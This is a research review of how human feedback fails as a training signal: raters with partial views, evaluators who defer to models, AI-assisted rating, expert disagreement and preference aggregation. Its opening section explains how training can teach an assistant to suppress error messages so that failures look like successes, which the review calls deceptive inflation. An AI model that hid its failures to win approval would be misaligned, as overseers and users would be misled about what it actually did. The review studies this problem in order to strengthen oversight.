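The rater then compares two outputs according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with these averages in place of the true values. A developer who assumes that raters saw everything will train a reward model that scores each history s by V(o), how good the history looked to the rater. Training on this score maximises the model's average apparent value, J_obs, instead of its average true value, J.

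The two averages differ because raters overestimate some histories and underestimate others. If E⁺ is the average overestimate and E⁻ the average underestimate, then

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

Lang and colleagues use these quantities to define two failures, both relative to the behavior that is actually best. A model shows *deceptive inflation* if raters overestimate it more on average and it looks better to them as a result. The definition does not require intent to deceive. A model shows *overjustification* if raters underestimate it less but it actually does worse, because it has sacrificed something valuable to make a good impression. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving how much work they did last week, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

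The paper's main theorem is that training on partial observations leads to at least one of these failures whenever the behaviour that looks best is not truly best and the truly best behaviour does not look best. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations, that the developer has unlimited comparisons, that raters choose as described above, and that training finds the behaviour with the highest learned score.

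The proof follows from the equation. Moving from the truly best behaviour to the best-looking one raises J_obs and lowers J, so the left side grows. The right side must grow too, which means E⁺ rises, E⁻ falls, or both. The theorem also applies to methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, but it doesn't establish how large the failure will be.

The formula assumes raters are more consistent than real people are, so Lang and colleagues expect problems in practice to be at least as bad. A rater who knew exactly how the model tends to behave, and reasoned perfectly from that knowledge, would make no error on average, but no real rater knows that much.

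The programming and reading experiments fit this framework if a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0 and evaluators are sure of their verdicts. E⁺ is then the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted. E⁺ rose in the experiments because accuracy barely changed while evaluators accepted a larger share of the wrong answers. Lang and colleagues cite the experiments as evidence of behaviour consistent with deceptive inflation, although these evaluators erred because they had limited time as well as limited information.

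### A failed installation that leaves no trace

In one of the paper's examples, an assistant installs software on a user's computer. It has already installed the graphics drivers, which is worth 1 point. It can now stop or try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running calculations on the graphics chip. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also add an instruction to the installation command that discards error messages, so that the log would still show a success but not a failure. The user dislikes hidden failures, so hiding one subtracts another point.

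The rater reads only the log. If it contains nothing about CUDA, either the assistant stopped after the drivers, for a total of 1, or it tried, failed and hid the failure, for a total of −5. If the rater thinks these are equally likely, they will value such a log at −2, the average. A visible failure has a total of −4, so hiding it raises the rater's estimate by two points even though it lowers the actual total by one.

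The table gives the average value of each choice. The first pair of columns assumes that installation works half the time and that the rater thinks a silent log is as likely to hide a failure as not. The second pair assumes that installation works only 10% of the time and that the rater is 90% sure a silent log hides a failure.

| Choice | True value (works 50% of the time) | Apparent value | True value (works 10% of the time) | Apparent value |
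|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install and discard errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When installation works half the time, normal logging is best for the user, but discarding errors looks best to the rater, so training selects it. The rater overestimates the value of discarding errors by 1.5 points on average, which is an example of deceptive inflation. Normal logging would look better only if the rater were more than five-sixths sure that a silent log hides a failure. In simulations, the trained assistant switched from hiding errors to normal logging exactly where the theory predicted.

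Suspicious raters can cause a different failure, called overjustification. The assistant should stop after installing the drivers when the next installation rarely works. But a suspicious rater would take the resulting silent log for a hidden failure, so training teaches the assistant to attempt the installation anyway, though it will probably fail, with full logging to prove that nothing was hidden. On average, this leaves the user 3.5 points worse off than stopping would.

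The theory assumes that the rater's beliefs are fixed. In the first situation, there is a failure behind every silent log after training. A rater who discovered this would suspect every silent log, and their new ratings would favour normal logging again. But the rater can't learn about the failures from the logs and would have to discover them some other way.

### Why modelling the rater's view helps only in part

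Casper and colleagues classed partial observation as a problem that better methods within RLHF could address. Lang and colleagues examined an obvious candidate, in which the developer works out what raters can see and what they believe about the rest, and takes both into account when learning from their choices. In the installation example, the developer would know that −2 was the rater's average over two possibilities and would no longer treat it as the value of a hidden failure.

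Even perfect knowledge of the rater's beliefs and unlimited comparisons may not be enough to determine what each outcome is worth, because the rater's choices reveal only averages. When CUDA installs successfully, the log looks the same whether or not the assistant arranged to discard errors. Both kinds of success are really worth 11 points. If the rater thinks they are equally likely, the choices show only that their average is 11. Values of 1 for a success with normal logging and 21 for a success with errors discarded would fit every choice just as well.

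A developer who happened to learn those values would train the assistant to hide errors. If installation works half the time, discarding errors would score 8 on average (half of 21 minus half of 5), compared with −1.5 for normal logging and 1 for stopping. More ratings would not correct the mistake, because raters see no difference between the two kinds of success.

Lang and colleagues call the remaining uncertainty the *ambiguity*. It is the set of changes to G that average to zero under the rater's beliefs for every possible observation and that could result from changing the rewards of individual steps. In their notation this is ker B ∩ im Γ, where B turns true values into the rater's averages and Γ adds up the rewards of individual steps. If the only such change is zero, the ratings determine the true values up to an added constant, which doesn't affect which behaviour is best.

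Developers can sometimes resolve the ambiguity. In a second example, the assistant installs Python and can then add NumPy, a library for numerical work. A successful NumPy installation normally leaves no message, so it looks the same as not trying. Ordinary training teaches the assistant to skip NumPy and still get credit for it if the rater is trusting, or to produce a long log that the user doesn't want if the rater is suspicious. But the developer can use the rater's other comparisons to work out the value of each step, and so the value of stopping after Python. The rater's average for the silent log is also known, so the developer can then calculate the value of a quiet success.

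The researchers tested this with a simulated rater in four situations, two from each example. Ordinary training failed in all four, while training that accounted for the rater's beliefs found the best behaviour in all but the first CUDA situation in the table, where the assistant still hid its errors. In the second CUDA situation, the ratings were again consistent with harmful values, but the assistant correctly learned to stop, which Lang and colleagues attributed to luck.

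The method would be much harder to apply to real raters, because their beliefs differ and none of them assigns a probability to every possible history behind a log of several thousand lines. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, and only then, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the learned values. They also give an example in which some of the values that fit the ratings would lead to worse behaviour than ordinary training.

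*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes a simpler option for cases where the rater's only handicap is missing information. The developer trains the reward model only on the logs the rater saw. If the training data also included failures hidden from a rater who approved, the reward model would learn that hidden failures are good. A reward model trained on the logs alone would learn only that visible errors are bad. It might then also penalize errors that are visible in the full record, but the paper presents this as a theoretical possibility.

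The remaining suggestions would give raters more information. Lang and colleagues propose combining many cheap ratings based on partial views with a few expensive ones based on the full record. They also suggest letting raters question the model about what they couldn't see, but that would help only if the developer could make the model answer truthfully, which is an unsolved problem.

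## Evaluators who defer to the model or to an AI assistant

A rater who knows that a model is usually right has a reason to agree with it before reading its answer. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output and pay too little attention to evidence against it. *Confirmation bias* is the broader tendency to look for and favour whatever supports an existing belief. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested how well people evaluate a model after hearing that it is right most of the time.

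### What agreement alone scores

Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly. An evaluator who always agrees with the model will be right 90% of the time and catch no errors. A more careful evaluator can score lower. One who catches half of the wrong answers but also rejects a tenth of the right ones will be right 86% of the time (81% from accepting right answers plus 5% from rejecting wrong ones).

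More generally, let p be the share of the model's answers that are right, a the share of right answers that the evaluator accepts, and c the share of wrong answers that the evaluator catches. Then

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × c

The evaluator beats deference only if c is greater than (1 − a) × p / (1 − p), where p is the share of the model's answers that are right, a is the share of right answers the evaluator accepts, and c is the share of wrong answers the evaluator catches. When the model is right 90% of the time, an evaluator who rejects 10% of right answers must catch more than 90% of the wrong ones to beat deference. When the model is right 99% of the time, an evaluator who rejects slightly more than 1% of right answers does worse than deference, even if they catch every error.

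Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of oversight. The careful evaluator above is more useful than the one who always agrees if a missed error does over 1.8 times as much harm as a false alarm. Ratings from someone who always agrees are also useless for training, since a reward model would learn from them only that the model's current answers are good.

### Questioning a model that is right three times in four

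In their first study, Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 people through Prolific. Each person answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. GPT-3.5 had answered three of each person's four questions correctly, so a person who always deferred to it would score 75%.

The instructions described the model as usually, but not always, right. Participants could question it freely but could not consult anything else. The instructions also suggested ways to test its answers, such as resetting the chat and asking again to see whether the answer changed. Half the participants first read two arguments by the model, one for each option. Participants spent a median of about seven minutes per question.

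Participants answered 55% of the questions correctly before the chat and 71% afterwards, significantly below the model's 75%. They were right on about 82% of the questions the model answered correctly, but on only 72 of the 192 it got wrong (37.5%). To score as well as someone who always accepted the model's answer, while still rejecting as many of its correct answers, they would have had to be right on about 54% of the questions it got wrong.

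Even 37.5% overstates how well participants scrutinised the model. In 20 of the 72 cases, GPT-3.5 supported the right answer during the chat, although it had given the wrong one earlier. In 40 cases, about a fifth of the model's wrong answers, participants got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer from its replies to several questions, or did both.

Reading arguments for both options made people significantly more accurate when the model was wrong, but this analysis was exploratory, and the arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy. People who hadn't read them gave better-calibrated probabilities. Recchia and colleagues suggest that this group trusted the model more, and the model was usually right, so deferring to a model can improve calibration scores too.

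### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

The second study gave evaluators more time, better pay and access to the web. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the UK through Upwork, who each worked through 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks for $17.50 per question. GPT-4 supplied an answer to each question with its reasoning, and 75% of its answers were right. The instructions again said that it was correct most, but not all, of the time.

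Evaluators estimated the probability of each option before seeing GPT-4's answer, after reading it, and after about 20 minutes of online research. They could not use chatbots. Half of them also received six questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

These research questions did not help. Final accuracy was 73% with them and 74% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. They also made no significant difference on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. A separate group of ten people, who did their research without seeing any AI answer, also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main study, and two others scored 50% and 58%.

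Online research made evaluators more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong. This happened even among later recruits, who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increased confidence to confirmation bias. They suggest that finding support for any of GPT-4's claims may have made people more confident in its conclusion.

One of their examples shows how this could happen. Evaluators had to choose between two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." Both translations began with the same four words, yet one of GPT-4's research questions was whether those words meant "At the funeral, I". Confirming that they did would make GPT-4 look reliable without helping evaluators choose. Experts who reviewed the research questions expected only about 40% of them to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

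But rising confidence in a wrong answer doesn't prove bias. A question that GPT-4 gets wrong may also have misleading sources online, which would sway an open-minded researcher too. A better test would take the questions GPT-4 got wrong and compare people who had seen its answer with people who hadn't. The group of ten is too small to establish whether there was bias.

### Why earlier results looked better

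These results conflict with the more encouraging findings in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022). People who could chat with a model did better on factual exam questions and reading comprehension than either people alone or the model alone.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on the factual questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they reached the right answer and 5.6 when they reached the wrong one. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If cross-examination had exposed the model's errors, longer conversations should have ended in right answers more often. The researchers suggest that people instead answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model.

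That strategy can beat both the person and the model even if the evaluator never checks the model's reasoning. Suppose an evaluator knows the answers to 30% of the questions and the model is right on 75% of the rest. Together they score 82.5% (30% plus 0.7 × 75%). If the model is also right 75% of the time on the questions the evaluator knows, that is 7.5 points better than the model alone. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the gain shrinks to 1.5 points. The strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't, so Recchia and colleagues chose subjects their participants were unlikely to know.

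The message counts are weak evidence for this explanation, because people may ask more about harder questions and also get more of them wrong. On the reading questions, the number of messages was not linked to accuracy, so the explanation may apply only to factual questions. Long conversations are still a poor sign of scrutiny, since people interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) described staying active in an exchange with an AI without necessarily reasoning about its content.

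### OpenAI's code critic

A developer can also give raters an AI assistant that looks for problems in an output. The assistant then influences which parts of the output the rater examines. The argument for accepting this influence is that raters miss too much on their own.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tested CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model trained to write critiques of code. Contractors planted subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, so the researchers had known errors to test against. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review.

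Other contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and edited it. Their reviews were more thorough than those of people working alone and contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own critiques. The contractors often deleted its comments rather than just passing them on, and their main contribution was filtering out false alarms. They added comments less often, and the finished reviews were no more thorough than CriticGPT's.

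The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, another contractor read the critique and reviewed the answer. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second contractors gave similarly low ratings 6% of the time. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged. Some reviewers may also have deferred to the critique.

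McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better models but didn't test this by training models on the assisted ratings. They acknowledge that AI critics could introduce consistent biases, which collecting more ratings would not remove.

### Which kinds of help caused over-reliance

Google DeepMind warned in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that raters might always defer to an assistant that "spoon-fed" them an answer with a persuasive explanation. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, tested different ways of helping raters. The raters checked 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses, each already labelled accurate or inaccurate.

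An AI fact-checker that searched the web was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of unaided raters. The researchers measured the AI's confidence by sampling 50 verdicts and counting how many agreed. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the raters' majority 71.3%. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%. This figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the cutoff using the same sentences.

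They then tested nine kinds of help, with a separate group of about 70 raters for each. The table shows how seven of the nine affected individual raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences, compared with a group that had no help.

| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | Rose from 71.3% to 79.3% | No significant change (61.5% to 64.0%) |
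| Verdict only | Rose | No significant change |
| Verdict and confidence score | Rose | Fell |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | Rose to 86% | Fell |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence score | Rose to 84% | Fell |
| Two opposing cases, as in a debate | No significant change | No significant change |

Showing the AI's verdict with its reasoning helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, so it brought no significant gain overall. Quoted evidence without a verdict was the only help that significantly improved overall accuracy. Jain and colleagues suggest that the quotes may still have been useful when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them.

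When a larger group used the evidence, their majority votes raised the combined accuracy of people and AI from 89.3% to 91.3%. Practice may explain part of this gain, since the unaided ratings came from an earlier round and people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, unaided raters reached 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1% in the first round. By then, evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing raters everything, including the verdict and confidence score, made them less accurate.

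Evidence helps only if raters read it critically. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reviews research in which people took the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. The assistant also chooses what to quote, and a model trained on approval may learn to quote selectively.

### The 2026 experiments

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, May 2026) tested assistance on a wider range of tasks. On questions where GPT-5-mini had low confidence, raters saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On 122 test questions, raters were right 38.3% of the time with this help and 28.4% without it, while the model alone scored 37.7%. Raters' accuracy rose by 17.4 points on the questions the model got right. On those it got wrong, the rise of 5.3 points was not statistically significant.

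The researchers also had the model break each question into smaller tasks and give raters the ones where its confidence was low. This raised accuracy by 25 points on reading comprehension but did not improve it on three sets of questions about deception. For those, the model had created tasks about the subject of the conversation, such as gardening advice, but none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously, which was what raters were supposed to judge.

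*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, run in October, which collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 items, including deceptive conversations and unsafe plans by AI agents. Some raters saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet in random order, without confidence scores. Others did smaller tasks that Gemini had created and often already filled in. The table shows the accuracy of three-person votes, split by whether the same model had answered correctly on its own. The figures for items the model got right are derived from the other results.

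| Model and kind of help | Model right | Model wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, no help | 76% | 36.7% | 62.5% |
| Sonnet, candidate answers | 84% | 20.6% | 61.7% |
| Gemini, no help | 78% | 36.2% | 62.5% |
| Gemini, smaller tasks | 89% | 21.8% | 64.5% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but raters with help corrected far fewer of the model's errors. Correcting those errors is the only way people add information to the model's own verdicts. On detailed unsafe plans, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and to 84.9% with smaller tasks.

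Hiding the order and confidence of the candidate answers did not solve the problem. In a lie-detection set, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong and another candidate was right, only 11% of the raters who chose one of the candidates chose the right one, well below chance. Sonnet's explanations may have misled them, or the wrong answer may have been tempting in itself.

Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not show that the help caused the differences. They also classified items by the answers the models gave on their own, which could differ from the advice raters saw. On two of the eight datasets, the models could search the web when answering alone but not when assisting.

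### The case for assistance

In the same experiment, though, both kinds of help raised accuracy by over 30 points on a set of questions about bias and fairness. Unaided raters may also do too badly to be a useful alternative, as OpenAI's reviewers did when looking for planted bugs.

People and models still make different mistakes. Someone who could always tell whether to trust Sonnet or the unaided raters would have been right on 78.0% of the items, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. Shi and colleagues tested 260 setups for making this choice automatically. Even with the best rule for each setup, the results averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

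One suggestion is to ask raters for their judgment before showing them the AI's. Recchia and colleagues did this in both studies, but their evaluators gave this judgment before doing any research, when most of them knew little about the question. Asking raters to do their research first might make them more willing to disagree with the model, but it would take longer than reviewing a finished answer.

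Shi and colleagues also want researchers to test assistance on confident but wrong answers, because systems that refer only low-confidence cases to people would never show them these errors. In Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiment, the AI's accuracy figures imply that it made about 236 errors, about 125 of them in sentences that the combined system left to it.

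## Expert raters who disagree, and what averaging them does

A developer who worries that raters know too little can hire experts, but experts with the same training and instructions may still judge the same answer differently. Their disagreement is harder to dismiss as a mistake. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate the safety and quality of chatbot answers on mental health. The psychiatrists agreed poorly on everything they rated.

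### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

The researchers wrote 90 messages from imaginary users with problems such as depression, psychosis, addiction and ADHD. The messages varied in how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. One user writes that he is drinking far more than he used to, while another hints that his after-work routine has become more elaborate. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered all 90.

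The psychiatrists had four to 13 years of clinical experience. They spent 90 minutes together discussing the rubric and practising on examples, then rated the answers separately without knowing which model had written them. The rubric had eight factors, each scored from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), with a written description of every score. Two factors covered the severity and likelihood of harm. The others were correctness, relevance, active listening, empathy, practical next steps, and "boundaries", meaning how clearly the chatbot stated its limits and recommended professional help.

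Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which estimates the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers. By convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor. For a single psychiatrist's ratings, the ICC ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening. The ICCs for the two harm factors were 0.161 and 0.186.

Averaging makes scores more reliable in this sense. If one rater's reliability is r, the reliability of an average over k raters is

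k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For boundaries, averaging three raters' scores raises reliability from 0.087 to 0.22. Reaching 0.75, which counts as excellent, would take about 32 psychiatrists. Their average would be stable, but it would reflect whatever mix of standards those 32 happened to hold.

The next table shows disagreement by topic, measured as the average distance of the three ratings from their mean. For comparison, ratings of 3, 4 and 4 give 0.44, and ratings of 3, 4 and 5 give 0.67.

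| Risk in a bad answer | Average distance from the mean |
|---|---|
| Reinforcing hallucinations | 0.602 |
| Supporting suicidal thoughts | 0.598 |
| Supporting self-harm | 0.566 |
| Going along with delusions | 0.564 |
| Reinforcing hopelessness | 0.495 |
| Encouraging avoidance | 0.492 |
| Supporting continued substance use | 0.482 |
| Reinforcing obsessive behaviour | 0.475 |
| Reinforcing a distorted body image | 0.469 |
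| Punishing ADHD behaviour | 0.461 |

The psychiatrists disagreed about every topic, and somewhat more about the most dangerous ones. Jafari and colleagues emphasise that disagreement was greatest about suicide and self-harm, although it was slightly higher for hallucinations in their own figures. The gap in disagreement between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is statistically significant but only 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

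A low ICC can also arise when most answers are about equally good, because raters then have little real difference to detect. This may partly explain the poor result for the harm factors, where one psychiatrist's average scores for severity and likelihood were 4.73 and 4.78 out of 5.

### The reasons the psychiatrists gave

The raters' scores differed most on boundaries. The psychiatrist the paper calls Rater C gave a score of 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, while Rater A's average was 3.8. In interviews after the rating, C explained that an answer earned a high score only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

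When A gives such an answer a 4 and C gives it a 2, their average is 3. Under the rubric, a 3 means that the answer has a partial disclaimer but is still slightly too directive. A reward model trained on the average would learn from a description that both experts reject.

Jafari and colleagues see this as a conflict of values that more calibration could not resolve, but the rubric probably contributed. Under the rubric, a 2 has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment, while a 4 states the chatbot's role clearly and recommends professional care when needed. An answer that recommends a doctor, offers no diagnosis and contains no disclaimer fits neither description. A rule for such answers would probably have brought A's and C's scores closer together, but whoever wrote it would have had to settle the conflict of values for the raters by deciding whether a chatbot must always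 say that it is an AI.

The interviews also showed broader differences between the raters. Rater A first considered whether an answer could hurt someone, and was generous to answers that could not. Rater B cared most about whether the user would seek help, because someone who gets a safe but cold reply may close the chat. Rater C stressed that a reply suited to one culture could be completely wrong for another.

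These explanations are plausible, but the evidence for them is weak. Only one psychiatrist represents each outlook, and the psychiatrists explained their ratings only after giving them. Nobody rated an answer twice, so the study can't show how often experts would disagree with their own earlier ratings. The paper also misreads C's harm scores as a sign that C saw the most danger. A 5 on the rubric means no foreseeable harm, so C saw the least. C was strict about quality and lenient about harm, which fits less well with the coherent outlook the paper describes.

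The consequences also depend on how a developer uses the ratings. If one rater scores every answer a point lower than a colleague does, both still prefer the same answers, so their disagreement would not show up in preference comparisons. But in a safety test with a pass mark, the choice of psychiatrist could decide the result.

### Telling error from different values

If a disagreement comes from error, fuller information, clearer instructions or a second look should reduce it. The most evidence on this comes from physicians who rated medical answers for HealthBench, a large test of medical AI. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a given criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

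Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the user's message left out context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. They may therefore agree that a medical question is open and that a good answer should say so. Missing context is easier for a developer to fix than medical uncertainty. The psychiatrists also lacked context. They had to imagine who was reading each reply, and B pointed out that another rater might imagine someone else.

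Differences in how strict physicians were in general explained only 2.4% of the variation in HealthBench judgments. One likely reason is that a yes-or-no criterion leaves less room for a personal standard than a five-point scale for empathy. But the criterion and physicians' strictness together left 81.8% of the variation unexplained, and missing context accounted for little of the disagreement. The rest could come from physicians judging inconsistently or from values that affect only certain cases. To tell these apart, someone would have to show the same physicians the same cases again.

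Clearer instructions can also raise agreement without making the ratings more accurate. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026), coders classified whether a chatbot had changed its position for a principled reason or had given in. Cohen's kappa rose from 0.52 to 0.74 after the researchers tightened the rubric. Under one of the new rules, coders had to count ambiguous cases as giving in. Such a rule makes coders agree more often whether or not it is right.

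Other mental health studies have found that clinicians disagree. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), 27 clinicians rated how concerning a chatbot's behaviour was, and their ratings had an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.31. Clinicians working on *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of chatbot conversations with adolescents, held two calibration sessions and still struggled to agree on the right approach to safety.

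*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) reports more mixed results. When two clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm" (27.5% of 229 disagreements). Yet an LLM judge's agreement with the clinicians ranged from 0.76 to 0.81, which suggests that the clinicians' ratings were fairly consistent overall. A good average can hide a few cases in which one expert recommends a response that another considers dangerous.

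Outside medicine, many disagreements have no correct answer. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined two sets of preference comparisons and categorized the causes of disagreement. Raters differed over the length and format of answers, whether the model should have refused, and matters of taste.

### Who the raters are

If people want different things from a chatbot, the result of a vote depends on who votes. Most preference datasets don't record who gave the ratings, but PRISM, a dataset from 2024, links the ratings of 1,500 people in 75 countries to their age, gender, ethnicity, religion and stated values. *PRISM-X* (2026), a later study that uses the data, reports that participants wrote their own opening messages and rated replies from up to four models on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

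*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk et al., 2024) compared how different groups ranked its 21 models. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall. A small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of these shifts may be noise, because even random samples of 100 people produced quite different rankings. Rankings also varied by topic, and some models did well on controversial subjects but badly on ordinary requests.

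The researchers then simulated letting one group choose a model for everyone. They repeatedly drew 100 people from the UK or US participants, found the model those people rated highest, and checked how well it suited others. When all the choosers came from one group, people outside that group tended to get a model they liked less. Compared with representative samples, samples of 100 white Americans chose models that suited the US population as a whole slightly better but suited non-white participants less well. An evaluation that reported only the overall average would have shown the improvement but not the loss to non-white participants.

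No choice of model would have pleased most people. Even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a US participant's favourite among the few they saw.

Demographic groups are also a crude guide to what individuals want. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose between answers that expressed different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. Preferences varied widely within every country, but the English answers of 21 language models covered the range of values preferred by only 41% of people.

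This sameness limits what researchers can learn from ratings, because raters can't choose an answer they never see. When the researchers drew four answers from the same model in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time. When they asked the model to write four answers representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. They used this method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people.

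### A majority that outvotes a greater benefit

Recruiting a representative group does not solve the problem of combining its votes. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A by 1 unit of benefit, and 40% prefer answer B by 3 units. The average advantage of A over B is

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

B is therefore better by 0.6 units on average. But if each rater chooses the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of comparisons and gets the higher score. The same reversal occurred in Casper and colleagues' example of raters who overlook an action's merit, though here no rater has made a mistake.

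*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives an example with the same structure. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers. Most of them come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income US students pay for college. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which is slightly more convenient for the majority but seriously hurts students who need the money.

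With only two answers, the majority decides. With more, Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that standard preference learning ranks answers by their *Borda count*, a score from voting theory:

Borda count of a = average over all answers b of P(a preferred to b)

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair equally common, and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

The Borda count makes the ranking of two answers depend on which other answers the raters saw. Suppose the developer adds answer C, which everyone considers a worse version of B. The 60% rank the answers A, B, C, and the 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, for an average of 0.6. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, for an average of 0.7, so B moves into first place even though no rater has changed their mind about A and B. If C had been a worse version of A instead,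 A would have averaged 0.8 and B 0.4.

In the first case, the Borda count happens to pick the answer with the greater benefit, but it can't do so reliably. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average benefits from choices like these, even with unlimited comparisons. Preference learning finds the right order if opinions vary around the average in the same way for every answer, but it can fail when some answers divide people more than others.

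Average benefit is a debatable goal. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) defends it with the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. The theorem shows that social welfare must be a sum of individual benefits if individuals and society both choose consistently under uncertainty, society treats everyone alike, and society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn, however, that favouring the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

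The argument also applies less directly to experts. A psychiatrist's rating is a judgment about what would help a patient, not a wish for the psychiatrist's own benefit. If 40% of psychiatrists believe an answer could cause serious harm, what matters is whether they are right, and neither a vote nor an average of how strongly they feel can settle that.

### How much benefit can be lost

People don't always choose the answer they prefer, and their inconsistency carries some information about how much they care. In the example with two answers, suppose each rater's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Someone who prefers A by 1 unit then picks it 73% of the time, and someone who prefers B by 3 units picks it 95% of the time. A wins only 46% of comparisons, so the vote now favours B, which is better on average. If raters become twice as sensitive to differences in benefit, they pick their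 preferred answers 88% and 99.8% of the time, and A wins 53% of comparisons, so more consistent raters would lead the developer to the worse answer.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how bad this can get. They measure each person's benefit from an answer on a scale from 0 to 1, and use β for how sensitive people's choices are to differences in benefit. On that scale, the two cases above correspond to β = 3 and β = 6. They define a method's *distortion* as the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit the method delivers, in the worst case and with unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 3 means people might get only a third of the benefit they could have had.

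If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

This is about 1.7 for β = 3, 3.0 for β = 6 and 5.0 for β = 10.

The proof uses a population with β = 6 in which 2.9% of people get a benefit of 1 from a special answer and nothing from any other. Everyone else gets 0.01 from each of the other answers and nothing from the special one. The special answer's average benefit is about 0.029, three times that of the others. But the few people who benefit from it choose it almost every time, while the rest choose against it only slightly more often than not, so the votes in every comparison split evenly and no method can use them to identify the special answer.

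Standard RLHF can do worse than this minimum. Gölz and colleagues compare it with Nash learning from human feedback, a method for finding a model whose answers would win at least half of comparisons against those of any other permitted model.

| Method | Distortion with no limit on drift | Distortion when the model must stay close to its starting point |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | At least about β when β is large, at most D² | Can grow exponentially with β, or without bound for some ways of choosing pairs |
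| Nash learning | D | D |

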